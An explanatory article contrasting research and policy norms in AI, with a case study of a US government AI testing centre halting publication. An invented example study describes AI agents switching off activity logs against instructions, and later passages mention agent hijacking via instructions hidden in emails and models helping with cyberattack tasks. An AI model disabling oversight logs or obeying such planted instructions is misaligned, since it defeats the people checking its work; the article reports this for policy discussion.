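# Clashing professional norms between AI research and AI policy work

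## What do AI research and AI policy work each expect of the people in them?

AI research and AI policy work deal with the same technology, and some people move between them, but their professional norms differ. These norms are mostly unwritten expectations that colleagues enforce by giving or withholding respect. AI researchers build, test and study AI systems, and they are expected to publish openly, state their uncertainty and criticise work in public. People in AI policy advise ministers and legislators, draft rules, run government testing centres, or campaign for and against laws. They are expected to be discreet, keep information confidential, appear neutral, stay on message and build coalitions, though the mix depends on the job. Both sets of norms have good reasons behind them, but a habit that earns trust in one field can lose it in the other.

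### What researchers expect of one another

The usual starting point for describing research norms is the sociologist Robert K. Merton's essay *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). Merton took the goal of science to be the growth of reliable knowledge and argued that four norms follow from it.

Under the first norm, findings belong to everyone. Merton called this "communism". BITSS's *Merton’s norms and the Scientific Ethos* explains that scientists now tend to say "communality" because of the original word's political associations. A discoverer keeps only the credit, which depends on publishing, so scientists have both a duty to publish and a selfish reason to do so. Merton's example of an offender is Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself. Aldous Huxley wrote that we feel such a man to be selfish and anti-social, and Merton took this criticism as evidence that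 the norm existed.

Universalism means judging a claim by impersonal standards, whoever makes it. Merton pointed out that no Nazi decree could invalidate the Haber process for making ammonia. Organised scepticism means suspending judgement and examining every belief, including those that other institutions treat as settled. Merton expected organised scepticism to cause trouble outside science because political and economic groups tend to see it as a threat to their power.

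Disinterestedness is the easiest of the four norms to misread. Merton thought that scientists behaved well because fellow experts could check their results, which made cheating unlikely to succeed, not because they were better people than lawyers. He added that this check weakens when experts deal mainly with laypeople, who cannot tell a sound claim from a spurious one. A minister taking advice on AI is usually in that position, so the check does less to keep researchers honest when they advise ministers than when they deal with each other.

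Later sociologists objected that scientists also follow opposite rules, or "counternorms", such as keeping their results secret. Merton's list describes what scientists praise and condemn better than it describes how they behave.

The norm in AI research is now to share work quickly and informally. Researchers post preprints, which are papers put online before peer review, and many release their code and data so that others can rerun the work. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, attributes this largely to speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told the magazine that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Some safety researchers publish first, or only, on LessWrong, an internet forum about clear reasoning that has become a meeting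 place for people who study how to make AI systems do what humans want.

Researchers also make these criticisms publicly and under their own names. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (studying a model's internals to see how it works) "misguided", and blamed the leaders of the AI company Anthropic and associated grant-makers. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, wrote on LessWrong that some established academics think the site's users are ignorant and overconfident.

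Stating uncertainty as a number is not on Merton's list, and much of science does without it. In a 2017 guide to "reasoning transparency" for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser complained that many scientific papers give little indication of how confident their authors are in each claim. He thought words like "likely" were good enough for side remarks, but recommended probabilities where they were worth the effort, partly because readers understand a word like "plausible" differently. One of his examples was a key premise in Open Philanthropy's case for working on AI risk, that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years.

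A number like that is a credence, a person's degree of belief that something is true or will happen, stated as a probability. The new user's guide to LessWrong describes using credences as a norm of the site. Where other people would call something "extremely unlikely", its users would give it a 1% chance or lower. The EA Forum is the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose donors pay for much of AI safety research. It suggests that writers open a post with an "epistemic status", a line on how sure they are. It also asks people to inform rather than persuade.

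The best-known credence in the field is p(doom), a half-joking name for the probability a person assigns to AI causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something about as final. The event and the time span vary from speaker to speaker, so two people who both say "10%" may be estimating different things. The habit of quoting such figures comes from the AI safety community and its forums. Many machine learning researchers publish for years without offering one.

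AI companies have also moved away from open publication. According to Transformer, in about 2022 firms such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind began restricting what their staff could publish, as they turned research into products. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through drafts, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look. This kind of review applies policy norms inside a research organisation. Merton had noticed an older version of the conflict in patents, which turn a finding into private property.

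### What policy work expects

No single essay sets out the norms of policy work as Merton's did for science, but governments have written down many of the rules. In Britain, for example, *The Civil Service code*, which is part of an official's terms of employment, forbids officials to disclose official information without authority, even after they leave. It also requires a minister's approval for any contact with the media. These rules are meant to protect frank advice, since a minister who expects to read an adviser's doubts in the newspaper will stop asking for them.

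The same code still forbids officials to mislead ministers or Parliament, or to leave inconvenient facts out of their advice. Officials and researchers both owe candour, but an official owes it mainly to the minister, in private, while a researcher owes it to anyone who reads the paper.

Non-attribution rules are a halfway arrangement between keeping a discussion private and publishing it. Under the best-known version, from the London international affairs institute Chatham House, people at a meeting may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it, the speaker's organisation, or who else attended. Resources for the Future, an American think tank, says in its *Chatham House Rule* that the arrangement helps groups learn more candid information. It fits awkwardly with research habits, because others can't check a claim if nobody may name its source.

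Apparent neutrality means being seen by all sides as having no stake in the outcome, whatever one privately believes. The British government's *General election guidance 2024* refers to the need to maintain impartiality "and be seen to maintain" it. This protects trust across parties. Under the civil service code, officials must keep the confidence of current ministers in a way that lets them build the same relationship with a future government. Jill Rutter, of the Institute for Government in London, recalls that the lead official on the Conservatives' privatisation programme was a committed socialist, and that everyone knew it. The official did the work because ministers had won an election and officials had not. On LessWrong, the same person might have disclosed their political views at the start of a post.

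Message discipline means that everyone who speaks for an organisation or coalition keeps to the same few agreed points. This protects the group's bargaining position. If a group is asking for yearly audits of AI companies and one of its members tells a reporter that an audit every three years would be enough, the other side will offer only that. Message discipline also suits legislators, who may give the subject ten minutes and will remember two points at most.

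Building a coalition also gives people in policy work a reason to keep some disagreements to themselves. A bill that would make AI companies report serious accidents might appeal to a trade union worried about workplace robots, a parents' group worried about chatbots, and some researchers who fear that AI systems will one day escape human control. All three can support the same clause as long as nobody insists that the others adopt their reasons or publishes a harsh critique of the parents' statistics.

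People in policy also pay close attention to the Overton window, the range of positions someone can voice in politics at a given time without being dismissed. If someone makes a remark outside it, others may stop listening to them on everything else. Such remarks can also widen the window, which is one reason people in AI policy disagree about how much to tell lawmakers.

### Which rules go with which job

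"Policy people" is too broad a label to be much use, because a rule that binds one of them may not apply to another. The political scientist Roger Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, offers a way to sort them. His introduction to the framework of his book *The Honest Broker* describes four roles for experts:

- The **pure scientist** does research and stays out of the decision.
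- The **science arbiter** answers factual questions for a decision maker, as an expert committee does.
- The **issue advocate** tries to narrow the choice, often to one option.
- The **honest broker** sets out the options and their consequences, and sometimes adds new ones, without pressing for any. Pielke's comparison is a travel website, which lists the flights and leaves the traveller to choose.

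The roles rest on different views of democracy. According to a review in American Scientist, experts in one view compete like any other interest group, while in the other they clarify the choices for decision-makers.

In the closing chapter of the 2007 book, Pielke calls advocacy a noble role in any democracy. He objects to the "stealth" advocate, who wants a particular outcome and presents the case for it as pure science. He also doubts that one person can be an arbiter or an honest broker on a hotly political issue, and would rather leave both jobs to committees. On his account, a lone AI researcher who brings a ministry a study and a bill they favour is an advocate and should say so.

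A career official must act neutrally and comes closest to the honest broker, though officials often also recommend an option. A scientist in a government agency, such as someone who tests models at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is nearer to a science arbiter. In the United States, an executive order in June took some job protections from thousands of federal employees who work on policy, as McKenzie (2026) reported in *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*. The posts are still career posts filled on merit, according to *Schedule Policy/Career*, a page from the federal personnel office (OPM). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will* reports that opponents think the order erodes the workforce's independence, while President Trump argues that it makes the bureaucracy answer to elected leaders.

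The Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Special Advisers* (2024) exempts British ministers' politically appointed advisers from impartiality, and their jobs end when their minister's does. But they must keep official confidences for life, may not take a public part in political controversy, and may speak publicly only with authorisation and on their minister's behalf. They must also coordinate their minister's announcements and interviews with the prime minister's office.

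A legislative staffer works for an elected member or a committee. Staffers may hold strong views, but speeches and bills go out under the member's name, and a staffer who becomes the subject of news coverage has made a mistake. A good staffer acts much like an honest broker inside the office, collecting arguments from people who would not meet with each other, but speaks for the member outside it.

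Think-tank analysts follow norms closest to those of research. They publish under their own names and argue with each other in print. But their influence depends on access to officials, which gives them a reason to keep confidences and be selective about public disputes. Pielke's scheme fits them loosely. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay on the website of the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), suggests a better match in Charles Lindblom's "thoughtful partisan", an analyst who admits to serving some interests over others but tries to help solve the problem instead of narrowing the options.

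Advocates do not have to be neutral. Everybody knows what they want, which makes them easy to deal with. They do have to keep to the agreed message and stay within what their allies will tolerate.

The same statement can break different norms depending on who makes it. If a career official tells a newspaper, without permission, that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the official has broken the rule on media contact and probably damaged their reputation for neutrality. An advocate who says the same thing hasn't broken any norm about media contact or neutrality, though their coalition may be furious. A researcher who posts it on LessWrong will be asked what time span the estimate covers.

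### One finding, written twice

The contrast is easiest to see on the page. The study, the department and all the figures below are invented. First, the abstract of the paper:

> **Do AI agents leave the log running?** We test whether AI agents switch off activity logging when it slows their work. We gave six language models 400 software tasks each, with a written instruction to leave the log on. Agents switched it off in 180 of 2,400 runs (7.5%; 95% confidence interval 6.5–8.6%). Rates for individual models ranged from 1% to 19%. A blunter instruction cut the overall rate to 4% but barely changed the worst model's rate. Two models often wrote that the tasks looked artificial, so behaviour in real use may differ. We think there is a 70% chance that the rate exceeds 1% in commercial use. We release all code and transcripts.

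Then the memo that an official writes to a minister a month later:

> **Subject:** Keeping records of what AI agents do in our offices
>
> **Decision needed by:** Thursday
>
> **Recommendation:** We recommend that you require suppliers to store activity logs where the AI agent cannot reach them.
>
> **Why now:** Three contracts come up for renewal in March. In laboratory tests, AI agents sometimes switched off the records that let staff check their work. Instructions alone did not reliably stop them.
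>
> **Options:** (1) Rely on suppliers' assurances, at no cost. (2) Add the requirement at renewal, for about £600,000 a year. Two of the three suppliers already comply. (3) Suspend the agents until suppliers prove the logs are safe, which would add six weeks to the permit backlog. We recommend option 2.
>
> **Handling:** The finance ministry is content. The staff union has seen a draft in confidence and will welcome the change. The third supplier will complain. We advise against a press release, since no incident has occurred here.

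A minister who read only the abstract would not learn what action to take, what it would cost, who would object or why it has to happen by Thursday. The researchers never tested storing the logs separately, so the central recommendation is the official's own judgement.

The researchers would dislike the word "sometimes". It could describe a model that misbehaves once in a hundred runs or one that misbehaves in nearly one in five, and the minister might well want to know which kind the department has bought. The confidence interval, the 70% credence, the remark about artificial tasks and any means of finding the study are also missing.

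Whether those omissions matter depends on the decision. Option 2 imposes little burden and would probably be sensible whether the chance of a problem in real use were 30% or 90%. If the official had recommended option 3, which would make everyone who needs a permit wait six more weeks, the doubt about artificial tasks would have belonged in the first paragraph.

The paper has nothing like the handling note, which is the part that most needs to stay private. If the note leaked, the union would be less willing to comment on the next draft, and the official would know less about who would object.

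## What happens to open publication when AI research is done for a government?

Some AI researchers work for governments, where the duty to publish conflicts with the rule against disclosing anything without permission. In June 2026, officials reportedly told the American government's AI testing centre to stop publishing, which it had done regularly until then.

The centre is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency in the Commerce Department. It runs evaluations, which test what an AI model can do and how easily people can misuse it. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It became CAISSI in autumn 2026, to fit President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

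### How CAISI stopped publishing

Many of CAISI's public reports dealt with Chinese "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. In September 2025 NIST announced CAISI's finding that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. That November CAISI judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model so far, though still behind the leading American models. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the most capable models of the day (CAISI, 2026).

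Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented CAISI's first DeepSeek report as a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and credited President Trump's AI plan for it. When a centre's boss describes its work this way, readers may reasonably suspect that it found what he wanted. CAISI is also not officially neutral between countries. NIST's page for it, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists among its tasks assessing "adversary" systems and ensuring American dominance of international standards.

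None of this makes the measurements wrong. DeepSeek's models are free to download, so a sceptic with enough computing power can rerun the public tests and check whether the gap is real. A government laboratory has no better defence against the accusation that its findings are political than letting outsiders repeat its tests, which they can't do if it stops publishing.

In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. In May, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the section of its website describing CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Testing continued, but outsiders no longer had an official account of what those companies had agreed to.

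On 2 June President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on AI and security. It tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which does electronic intelligence) and the government's civilian cyber defence agency to build a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how good AI models are at attacking computer systems. Models above a classified threshold become "covered frontier models", and the government asks their developers to hand them over voluntarily for up to 30 days before giving them to anyone else. The NSA's director decides when developers and researchers may see an assessment.

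The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. Governments routinely classify what they know about both. Under the order, anyone who wants to share a result has to explain why, whereas researchers expect an explanation from the person who wants to keep it private.

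The reported instruction to CAISI came separately, and the evidence for it is less direct. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The officials were reportedly worried that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. CAISI would go on testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

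On 26 June, Senator Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office. Budd argued that open findings help American researchers and companies build better tests, and that CAISI's reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He accepted the security worries and asked the two officials to allow publication "to the extent possible". His office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), was blunter than the letter, which gave the officials room to agree without admitting a mistake.

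CAISI (2026) published again on 17 July, releasing an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Six days later, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, released a joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated in August. Both reports were about Chinese models. That would fit a pause aimed at reports on American models, although no such distinction appears in the press accounts of the instruction.

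Between those two reports CAISI lost another director. Chris Fall resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST took over as acting director. The rest of the government's testing programme was no more open. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but CBS News (2026) found in September that it had still not released the text. The administration then settled a freedom-of-information lawsuit with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project. It later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

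*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. The story also said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who stayed anonymous to protect people still working there. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

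If the earlier report is right, CAISI's senior staff will answer to one of the officials who told it to stop publishing. Critics told the AP that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to please the tech industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget is small, at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

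In late November the news section of the centre's web page still showed July's GLM-5.2 assessment, and in early December the pause appeared to be in force. Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through partners. In October the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. The models typically got half the questions right, and often answered even when they recognised that the answer could be used for harm.

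Officials who give up publishing normally gain influence with decision-makers in return. CAISI seems to have had little influence either. According to Transformer, the center apparently tested one of Anthropic's most capable models days before the administration restricted two models, Mythos and Fable. The test results seem to have had little effect on the decision.

### Which findings are dangerous to publish?

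People argue for secrecy mainly because an evaluation can reveal weaknesses that attackers could use, and because companies will share more information if they trust the government to keep it confidential. Both arguments are sound, but neither applies to everything in an evaluation. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, CAISI published some kinds of information and withheld others.

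It published the scores, including those of named American models. On ExploitBench, for example, a model receives a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw and must build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. These scores don't help anyone break into a browser, but a company's security staff can use them to judge roughly what a downloadable model can do compared with the best closed ones.

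CAISI also published enough of its method for others to challenge it. It gave the model version, hardware and settings, and reproduced two of Z.ai's own results to rule out errors in its set-up. It warned that its scores on one well-known software test tend to be lower than other evaluators'. Publishing such details is ordinary good practice in research and seems unlikely to endanger anyone.

CAISI keeps some of its benchmarks private, including PortBench, which tests how well models can rewrite a program in a different programming language. If the test questions were online, future models might train on them and score well without having the underlying ability. Max Fenkell of Scale AI gave FedScoop the same reason for keeping DualChem's data away from models.

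Keeping PortBench's questions private was useful with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench, CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. The drawback is that outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair. The GLM-5.2 result is a reason to withhold the questions, but not the scores.

The security argument is strongest for working attacks, because anyone could use a published attack as is. CAISI built a system that searches for ways to "hijack" an AI agent, for instance by hiding instructions in an email that the agent will read. CAISI reported how often the attacks succeeded but kept the test private, and it did the same with its questions on sensitive biology.

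Security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the maker privately and publish once there is a fix. That works for a model that a company runs on its own servers, but it works badly for open-weight models, because nobody can update the copies that people have already downloaded. Some attacks on open-weight models may have to stay private for as long as people use those models.

The decision to publish is harder when the finding is simply that a safeguard doesn't work. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 never refused to help on ten tasks that involved building a cyberattack. That finding could lead attackers to choose the model, but they could also learn it by trying the model themselves. A hospital or bank choosing an AI supplier probably wouldn't run the test. Publication therefore seems to help defenders more than attackers here, although the balance would shift if the weakness were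 difficult to find.

The argument about keeping companies' confidence covers different facts. CAISI measured the American models' full abilities using versions with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't get. No law requires companies to provide this access, so a company that dislikes what CAISI publishes may withdraw it. That is a good reason to keep quiet about unreleased models and about how a company's safeguards work. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the scores of a product already on sale, since any competent group can test that product without permission.

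Some results are sensitive even when only the numbers are published. If an unreleased model's high score were made public, a foreign intelligence service would know which company was worth stealing from. The officials who worried about Mythos may have had a similar risk in mind. That risk could justify holding back a few reports until the models were released, but not holding back every report, and the July reports suggest that the administration agreed.

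Secret tests can also be wrong, and few people are in a position to notice the errors. The AP contrasted AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. Under the executive order, the NSA's director helps set the classified standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside experts to catch mistakes.

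### What the British institute publishes

UK AISI does similar work and has continued to publish. In July 2026 it released its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarised in his newsletter (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). On 70 narrow tests, GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. Across recent open models, the institute estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

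CAISI had also found that GLM-5.2's cyber ability matched Opus 4.6's. The two government institutes work together, so this isn't fully independent confirmation. But because both published, a reader who suspects the British result was a fluke can compare it with CAISI's.

The British institute also withholds information. In a 2024 statement on its approach to evaluations, it said it would keep details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. It also said it would publish a selection of results, leaving out proprietary information and anything sensitive for national security. When it published results for five language models that May, it called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow instead of naming them.

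The joint report on Kimi K3, another model from Moonshot AI, shows what readers lose when names are missing. It describes the Chinese model closely but doesn't name the U.S. models it compares it with. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average and finished the attack once in ten tries. "The most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached step 28.5 on average. The report also explains that the simulation is easier than real life because nobody is defending the network.

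Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the unnamed American models averaged 76.2% on the attack-building test, against 32.2% for Kimi K3. Their average is far above the 57.2% that CAISI had reported for Mythos Preview earlier in July. The tests may have been run slightly differently, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in one report and 24% in the other. But a 2.6-point difference can't account for a 19-point jump, so the unnamed models were probably newer or stronger than Mythos Preview. A reader can't tell which models they were, or whether one outstanding model pulled up the average. The conclusion that Kimi K3 was well behind is probably safe, but outsiders can't rerun the comparison to check it.

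UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers, so it depends on companies' consent. In 2025 the British government signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI that promises fuller sharing of technical information with the institute. The memorandum is public, but it is a voluntary statement of intent and doesn't set binding terms for publication.

Some of the institute's findings reach the public through the companies. Developers usually release a new model with a "system card", a document describing the model's abilities, risks and tests. Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none that CAISI found. The company can fix a problem before the public learns that it existed. But the company also writes the card, so readers get its account of the findings.

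Transformer also thinks UK AISI has more influence inside its own government than CAISI does. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with Britain's national cyber security agency. It also has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, so its influence can't all be due to publishing. Still, the comparison is evidence against the idea that a government laboratory has to choose between publishing and being useful to ministers.

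### Publishing by negotiation

Outside evaluators of AI companies face a similar choice. They can test released products and publish whatever they like, or accept conditions in exchange for much more access. In 2026 the two leading American companies wrote down some of those conditions.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from the non-profit evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

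On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

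So the redacted report included the conclusion but left out most of the best evidence for it. Even a redaction of a few words can remove the part that would have convinced a sceptic. Anthropic's reason may be sincere, since a company worried about a race would want to keep methods for speeding up AI research away from its rivals. But a company that only wanted to win the race would do the same, so an outsider reading the redacted report can't tell which motive was behind it.

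METR told readers how much was missing, so they can give the estimate less weight than one they could check, but more than a figure from Anthropic's own press office. METR also remained free to criticise Anthropic. In a separate review, it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator that needed Anthropic's approval for each report might have found it difficult to keep that criticism in.

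OpenAI's terms are similar but looser in places. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A right to request a delay is weaker than a right to impose one, though an evaluator that hopes for an invitation next year may not feel free to refuse. Each evaluator also works within an agreed scope, which may matter more than the redactions because it limits what the evaluator can examine and therefore report.

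These terms still give evaluators more freedom to publish than CAISI's staff appear to have. METR can publish a conclusion that Anthropic dislikes. If the press reports are right, a scientist at CAISI needs permission to publish anything, and has little recourse other than quitting in order to speak, as some researchers at AI companies have done.

A government could borrow parts of the arrangement without revealing real secrets. It could list the models it has tested, publish overall scores once those models are on sale, and say which parts of each report it has withheld and why. For material that has to stay classified, the Federation of American Scientists proposes using government-contracted research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on funding from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still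 make the final decision. These centres could catch badly designed tests, which is the main purpose of checking, but other researchers couldn't build on the classified work, and the public would have to trust the assessors.

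## Can a researcher with known views be accepted as neutral?

Anyone hiring for a government post can look up a researcher's published opinions. The formal rules in Britain and the United States allow officials to hold strong views and to have published them before they joined. In the best-known disputes over AI researchers in the American government, critics mostly objected to the researcher's employer, funder or friends.

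### What the impartiality rules cover

The British civil service code defines impartiality as acting solely on the merits of the case and serving governments of different parties equally well, whatever the official's own political beliefs. It forbids officials to let those beliefs determine their advice, to use official resources for a party, or to favour particular people or interests without justification.

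Under separate rules, serving senior civil servants and those in the grades just below may not speak publicly or publish articles on matters of national political controversy. A researcher who wrote an essay calling for a ban on superintelligent AI and then took a senior job in a ministry could leave the essay online, but probably couldn't publish another.

The main American law, the Hatch Act of 1939, bars civilian employees of the executive branch from using their authority to influence an election, running for partisan office, raising money for candidates, or doing anything for a party while on duty. Most may campaign in their free time, though staff at some agencies, including the NSA, may not. The Act applies to activity aimed at the success or failure of a party, a candidate or a partisan group, and it preserves employees' right to express opinions on political subjects. A CAISI scientist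 can therefore state a p(doom) without breaking the Hatch Act, but can't email colleagues from the office asking them to vote for a senator who shares that view.

American ethics regulations deal with former employers, but the code's rule on political impartiality and the Hatch Act don't. For a year after leaving a company, an official should normally stay out of any specific matter to which that company is a party, if a reasonable person who knew the facts would doubt the official's impartiality. The agency can authorise an exception. Under the same regulations, nobody has to stand aside because of their political, religious or moral views.

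There is a practical reason for this difference. An ethics lawyer can list a person's past employers and shares, but a rule against opinions would exclude everyone who has thought hard about AI. Still, the rules can't make an official seem neutral. That depends on colleagues, politicians and the press, who can object to whatever they like.

### Collin Burns and his former employer

Burns was a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He started as CAISI's director on a Monday in April 2026, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned that he had worked for Anthropic. One also said that some senior White House figures had not heard about his selection in advance.

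The Commerce Department gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department picked Chris Fall while Burns was still in onboarding, and that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. The two accounts are compatible, since the department could have changed its choice because the White House told it to.

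At the time, Anthropic was in a public dispute with the administration. It had told the Pentagon that nobody could use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, MeriTalk reported, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". In the published accounts, nobody objected to anything Burns had said or written about AI.

An objection to Burns's employer could have been based on an ordinary conflict of interest. CAISI tests models from a handful of companies, and a director who had just left one of them would be judging both his former colleagues and their rivals. Under the one-year rule, Burns would normally have had to stay out of testing Anthropic's models, an awkward restriction for the head of a testing centre. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said Burns gave up valuable Anthropic stock to take the job, which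 reduced the financial side of the conflict.

But the administration accepted industry ties elsewhere. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser, sold some of his technology holdings, but Michigan Public (2025) reported that he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in companies with ties to AI. He served under ethics waivers, which let former industry insiders work for the government despite such interests. A waiver for Burns would have been no more unusual than one for Sacks. The more likely explanation, as Ball also concluded, is that Burns came from a company the White House saw as an opponent, and selling shares or recusal doesn't change that.

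Fall had a more conventional background. He had run the Energy Department's science office in the first Trump administration and then worked for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. He still left after three months, so an uncontroversial background doesn't guarantee a long stay.

### Paul Christiano and his circle

Stated beliefs might have mattered most in Christiano's case. He led research at OpenAI on making language models do what people want, and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its behaviour. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In a 2023 podcast he put the chance of "doom" at 50/50, a remark that SiliconANGLE (2024) repeated when he joined the government.

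Christiano's position was less extreme than the figure suggests. In a LessWrong post from the same month, *My views on "doom"*, he gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover. The number close to 50% was for the much broader possibility that humanity would somehow irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff were threatening to resign over Paul Christiano's expected appointment to the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). The article cited at least two anonymous sources but didn't specify how many people had made the threat or whether the sources worked at NIST, so the "revolt" in its headline could have been large or very small.

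The staff reportedly feared that Christiano's association with effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the long-term future should be a priority, would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also complained that managers had rushed the hire through without telling anyone. The article didn't mention his probability estimates or his four years at OpenAI.

The complaint changed as others repeated it. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, quoting the technology site Ars Technica, said that staff were revolting "seemingly because of" his "AI doomer" views. That is an inference about the motives of staff VentureBeat hadn't named. It may be right, since someone who dislikes longtermism probably also dislikes forecasts of catastrophe, but it is weak evidence that publishing a credence caused the complaint.

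A reasonable objection to his beliefs is that someone in charge of AI safety helps choose which dangers to measure. If that person thinks an AI takeover is fairly likely, a small budget may go towards tests for it instead of tests for fraud or bias. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists came close to this objection when he told VentureBeat that NIST was known for methodical, highly grounded measurement, and that testing for "hypothetical risks" was uncharted territory.

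Kaushik also thought Christiano was "extremely qualified" for much of the work, because President Biden's executive order had already required NIST to examine chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The job was narrower than the public argument suggested. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), he would design and run tests for abilities "of national security concern". Other scientists could check such tests whether or not they agreed with his forecasts.

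Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed him anyway in April 2024. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, he went on to work for the centre under both the Biden and Trump administrations, and was still a senior technical adviser at CAISI when he joined the foundation's board in September 2026. So the White House removed Burns, whose public opinions nobody had complained about, while a colleague known for estimating a 50/50 chance of doom kept his government role. An adviser attracts less attention than a director, which may explain some of the difference. But his case is still evidence against the idea that publishing such an estimate makes someone unemployable in government.

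Because of the board seat, Christiano will recuse himself in his role as a government adviser from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations, according to a footnote in the foundation's announcement. Recusal from model evaluations excludes him from much of the centre's work. His beliefs had not led anyone to require a similar recusal.

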